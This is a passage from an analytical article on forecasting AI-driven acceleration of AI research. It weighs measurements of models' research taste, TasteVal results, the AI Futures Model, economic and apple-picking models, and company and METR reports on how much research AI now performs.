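Thomas Kwa of METR has applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's code output, in a post whose conclusions some of his colleagues dispute. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. A reader calculated that code output could at most double if other work took half of researchers' time and every project needed fixed amounts of coding and other work. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code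 per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Under the same assumptions, other work could have taken no more than an eighth of the time. It seems more likely that engineers now write more code per project, some of which may be extra experiments and some waste. One commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

### Research taste in two forecasting models

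The AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, simulates how AI development might speed up as AIs take over the work. Once they do all the coding, the speed of further progress depends heavily on how quickly their research taste improves. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which leads to better AIs with better taste.

If this loop is strong enough, it produces what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come sooner than the last. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within 48 months, though in practice some other resource would run short first.

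Until recently, forecasters had to set the growth rate of taste by judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn tried substituting the rate they had measured with TasteVal, in which models design experiments for a fixed coder. They expressed the rate per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability. Taste has doubled every 4.6 points on TasteVal since December 2025, compared with about every 8 points under Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026.

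| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for TasteVal's figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so it includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo had assumed. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues and that taste grows as fast in large-scale AI development as in single-processor tasks.

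#### The economic model

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could accelerate its own progress without any growth in human labor or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calibration, it requires:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the main research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. Scaling studies suggest about 6.5 for the third. For the product to exceed 1, the second term must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or 0.154, so each point on the capabilities index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate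 9 percent, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. The product is then about 0.59, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.59 percent, then 0.34 percent, and the effect dies out. They expect the 9 percent to rise, and stress that every input is uncertain.

Taste has no term of its own in this model. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of it as one reason why research might still need scarce human labor, which would hold the second term down. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a separate channel, on the reasoning that better taste makes each hour of experimental computing produce more. A doubling every 4.6 points is a growth rate of 0.151 per point. If AI directs all the experiments, the condition becomes roughly:

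0.151 × share of spending on experiments + γ × share of spending on AI researchers > 0.154

Here γ is the return to using a more capable model relative to running more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at between 0.15 and 0.3. If 60 percent of spending goes to experiments, 40 percent goes to AI researchers and γ is 0.2, the total is 0.171 and the acceleration sustains itself. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers and 30 percent to experiments, the total with the same γ is 0.119, which is too low to sustain it. The result depends on how fully AI takes over research, including the parts that TasteVal leaves out.

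### Does problem choice improve as fast as experiment design?

The substitution into the AI Futures Model relies on an assumption that TasteVal can't test. Kokotajlo's parameter covers all of taste, including choosing problems, while TasteVal covers designing and interpreting experiments on problems it supplies. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the other parts of taste improve at the same rate, and say that their forecasts are upper bounds if those parts improve more slowly.

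As a rough calculation, suppose problem choice and experiment design contribute equally, so overall taste grows at the average of their two rates. If problem choice didn't improve at all, taste would double every 9.2 points, slower than Kokotajlo assumed before anyone ran TasteVal. The substitution would then lower the probability of a taste-only singularity. It would raise the probability only if problem choice doubled at least once every 31 points or so. In the economic model's first example, a doubling every 9.2 points would reduce the total from 0.171 to 0.125, which is below the threshold.

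One result weakly supports the assumption. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, the newer of two models lost a somewhat smaller share of its multiplier than the older. If models were improving only at following a clear score, the newer one should have lost more. But the sample was small, and working out how to measure progress on a given problem still falls short of choosing the problem.

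I see no good reason to assume by default that models will improve at choosing research problems as fast as they improve at solving them. Choosing problems is harder to train, because a developer can reward a model for reaching a score in fewer hours but may wait years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Equal rates are still possible, since general improvements in reasoning could raise both skills.

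#### Two trends from the same runs

Even for the part that TasteVal measures, the speed of improvement depends on the metric. The compute multiplier, which compares how long a model and an expert take to reach the same result, has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. The quality of the final result relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

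These trends can coexist because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.95 after 10 hours and 1 after 40. A model that scores 0.95 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, and a model that scores 1 in the same time has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only about 5 percent higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. The multiplier is the right figure for a company that is short of computing time. The slower trend is more informative about whether models will find things that experts can't.

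### Are new ideas the bottleneck?

Some researchers doubt that a trend like this can continue without new ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research problem to a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly, while a robot quickly picks everything up to a certain height and nothing above it:

apples left = λ × e^(−human effort − robot effort) + (1 − λ) × e^(−human effort)

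Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and each kind of effort is the money spent multiplied by how fast it finds apples. Suppose λ is 0.6 and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. Of every 100 original apples, 30 low ones and 20 high ones remain. A robot that finds nine-tenths of the low ones picks 27 apples and leaves 23 in all. Running it again for just as long picks only 2.7 more, leaving 20.3.

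The model predicts that each new generation of agents will bring a jump in progress, after which people continue to make progress at their old rate. Most other models predict a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty's evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest, cut the time by 21 percent, while two contributions credited to AI systems saved about 1 percent each. In another project, Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program. The agent kept about 20, mostly adjustments to settings, which together made training about 11 percent faster.

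That evidence is from spring 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved since. TasteVal is more recent and still found no invented components, although its human experts invented none either. A more basic weakness of Cunningham and Shetty's model is that it defines a low apple as one the agent can pick, so no success by an agent can count against the theory. Its prediction that a second run of the same agent should find much less than the first is easier to test. There is some sign that agents are beginning to make progress later in a run. On TasteVal, 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved in the last 10 of their 40 hours, compared with 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's.

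#### When ordinary improvements are enough

The apple-picking model also shows how AI progress could accelerate without new ideas. When the research problem is AI itself, the apples make the next robot taller. Suppose each extra centimeter of height brings three more apples within reach, and each apple adds 0.4 centimeters to the next robot. One extra centimeter then leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 centimeters in the next generation, so the gains grow. With only two apples per centimeter, it leads to 0.8 centimeters, so the gains shrink. The outcome depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain, which nobody knows.

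The training contest supports this position better than the comparison with Muon suggests. Combining a few known techniques sped up training by 32 percent, and importing another sped it up by 30 percent. Both beat Muon, but they relied on techniques that people had already invented. If people keep supplying new ones, agents may keep finding easy improvements around them.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why the gains could still stop. If training a model has two stages of equal cost and AI makes one of them 20 times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.05, a factor of about 1.9. Even if that stage became free, the total would only halve. They expect the biggest gains where checking a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Progress could then come in spurts, each ending when it reaches a part AI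 can't yet improve.

### What famous problems add

AI solutions to open mathematics problems are the best evidence that models can come up with their own approach, because experts had usually tried the obvious methods already and a judge can't overrate a computer-checked proof. OpenAI's model solved a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by avoiding a definition that mathematicians had thought they needed. This makes it hard to argue that models only carry out other people's approaches. The lack of inventions in TasteVal is therefore probably due more to its short tasks than to a general limit on what models can do.

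Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared AI tools to machines that can jump two meters and reach the tops of the lowest walls. At the time, AI had helped solve about fifty problems from a well-known collection, and Tao expected a later advance in the models to bring "a few more". The October release alone had results on 372 problems, so AI could make progress on much harder problems than it had seemed able to.

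Another of Tao's remarks is more relevant to forecasting. He said the tools either succeeded or failed, and were very bad at identifying intermediate stages to work on first. Finding a useful intermediate problem is a form of problem finding. In the Navier–Stokes effort, agents solved a simpler problem first, but it was OpenAI's staff who decided to build on it. The success therefore shows originality in approach more clearly than in deciding what to work on.

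Famous problems also suit models unusually well because everyone agrees on what would count as a solution, and thousands of agents can fail and waste only computing time. A hospital testing a disinfectant can't run thousands of trials, and the result of one trial may be ambiguous.

### Can models predict which experiments will work?

A researcher who can predict results doesn't need to run every experiment. Kanke's rTaste study tests whether models can predict the results of experiments they propose themselves. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each received seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, working once alone and once as a team of copies. It set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five experiments. A separate model then tried to run all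 the proposed experiments.

Three model auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. About 5 percent of the experiments opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of its correctness argument.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the average pass rate from the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five short descriptions did about as well, so the proposing model's reading and literature search gave it no measurable advantage.

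Its rankings were less useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite 38 percent of the time, against 20 percent for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written first did about as well, and models tended to write the obvious experiments first. The auditors also preferred obvious experiments, which may have raised the scores of both methods. All the judgments came from models, so we don't know whether researchers would have ranked the experiments better. The models also knew that every experiment would run, and might choose more carefully if poor choices wasted a limited budget.

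#### Training for prediction

Training may make models better at predicting which research ideas will succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of published ideas from benchmark leaderboards. Given a research goal and descriptions of two methods, models had to predict which had scored higher. A small model trained on most of the pairs was right on 77.1 percent of the rest, while the much larger GPT-5, without this training, was right on 61.1 percent. They also checked that the trained model wasn't just picking longer descriptions or newer methods.

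This suggests that models can learn part of taste from records of past experiments, so a developer that trained for it directly might make faster progress than the current trend. But both ideas in each pair were good enough to publish, and the benchmark supplied the goal. A model could become excellent at this test and still be unable to tell which goals are worthwhile.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict the score itself, using 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. They compared each model's errors with those from repeating the previous score, and reran some experiments nine times to estimate how much error no forecaster could avoid. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the unavoidable error. If the trend continues, future models will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030, much later than a multiplier that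 doubles every three months would imply.

### What the companies report

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research is done by AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

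By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. This measures running time, not how much the agents got done. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though with much more computing power than a year earlier. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

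OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Output grew in every phase, but high-level planning remained a very small share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The small share is only weak evidence that models can't do these things, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to make it themselves. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures, since the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

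Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first measure would be more useful to forecasters if companies reported it separately for each part of research, because a company where AI did 95 percent of the work could still depend on people to choose every problem.

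METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

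Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This doesn't settle whether choosing problems will become a bottleneck. If choosing problems takes 10 percent of the time and stays at human speed, progress can become at most 10 times faster, and a doubling is far below that limit. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where somebody has already chosen the problem.

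### What each result allows a forecaster to infer

| Kind of result | What a forecaster can infer | What a forecaster can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Word-association and divergent-thinking scores | How unusual or varied a model's answers are on that test | Whether it can find a research problem |
| Ratings of proposals | Whether experts find the ideas promising, if the experts agree | Whether the ideas would work |
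| Assigned ideas that researchers carried out | How ideas from different sources turn out with similar execution | How either source would choose problems freely |
| Matches with later papers | Whether a model anticipates what researchers do | Whether it would find good problems that they neglect |
| TasteVal's compute multiplier | How efficiently a model designs and reads experiments on a fixed problem | How fast problem choice is improving |
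| Solutions to famous open problems | That models can originate approaches where a solution is easy to check | How often they would do so on ambiguous problems, or whether they would choose good ones |
| Predictions of experimental results | Whether a model could save some experiments by forecasting them | Whether the experiments are worth running |
| Companies' usage figures | Which work people now delegate to models | What models could do if people delegated everything |
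| Faster progress inside a company | That research with AI is speeding up while people still direct it | Whether it would continue without them |
| Simulations such as the AI Futures Model | Which assumptions change the forecast most | A date more reliable than those assumptions |
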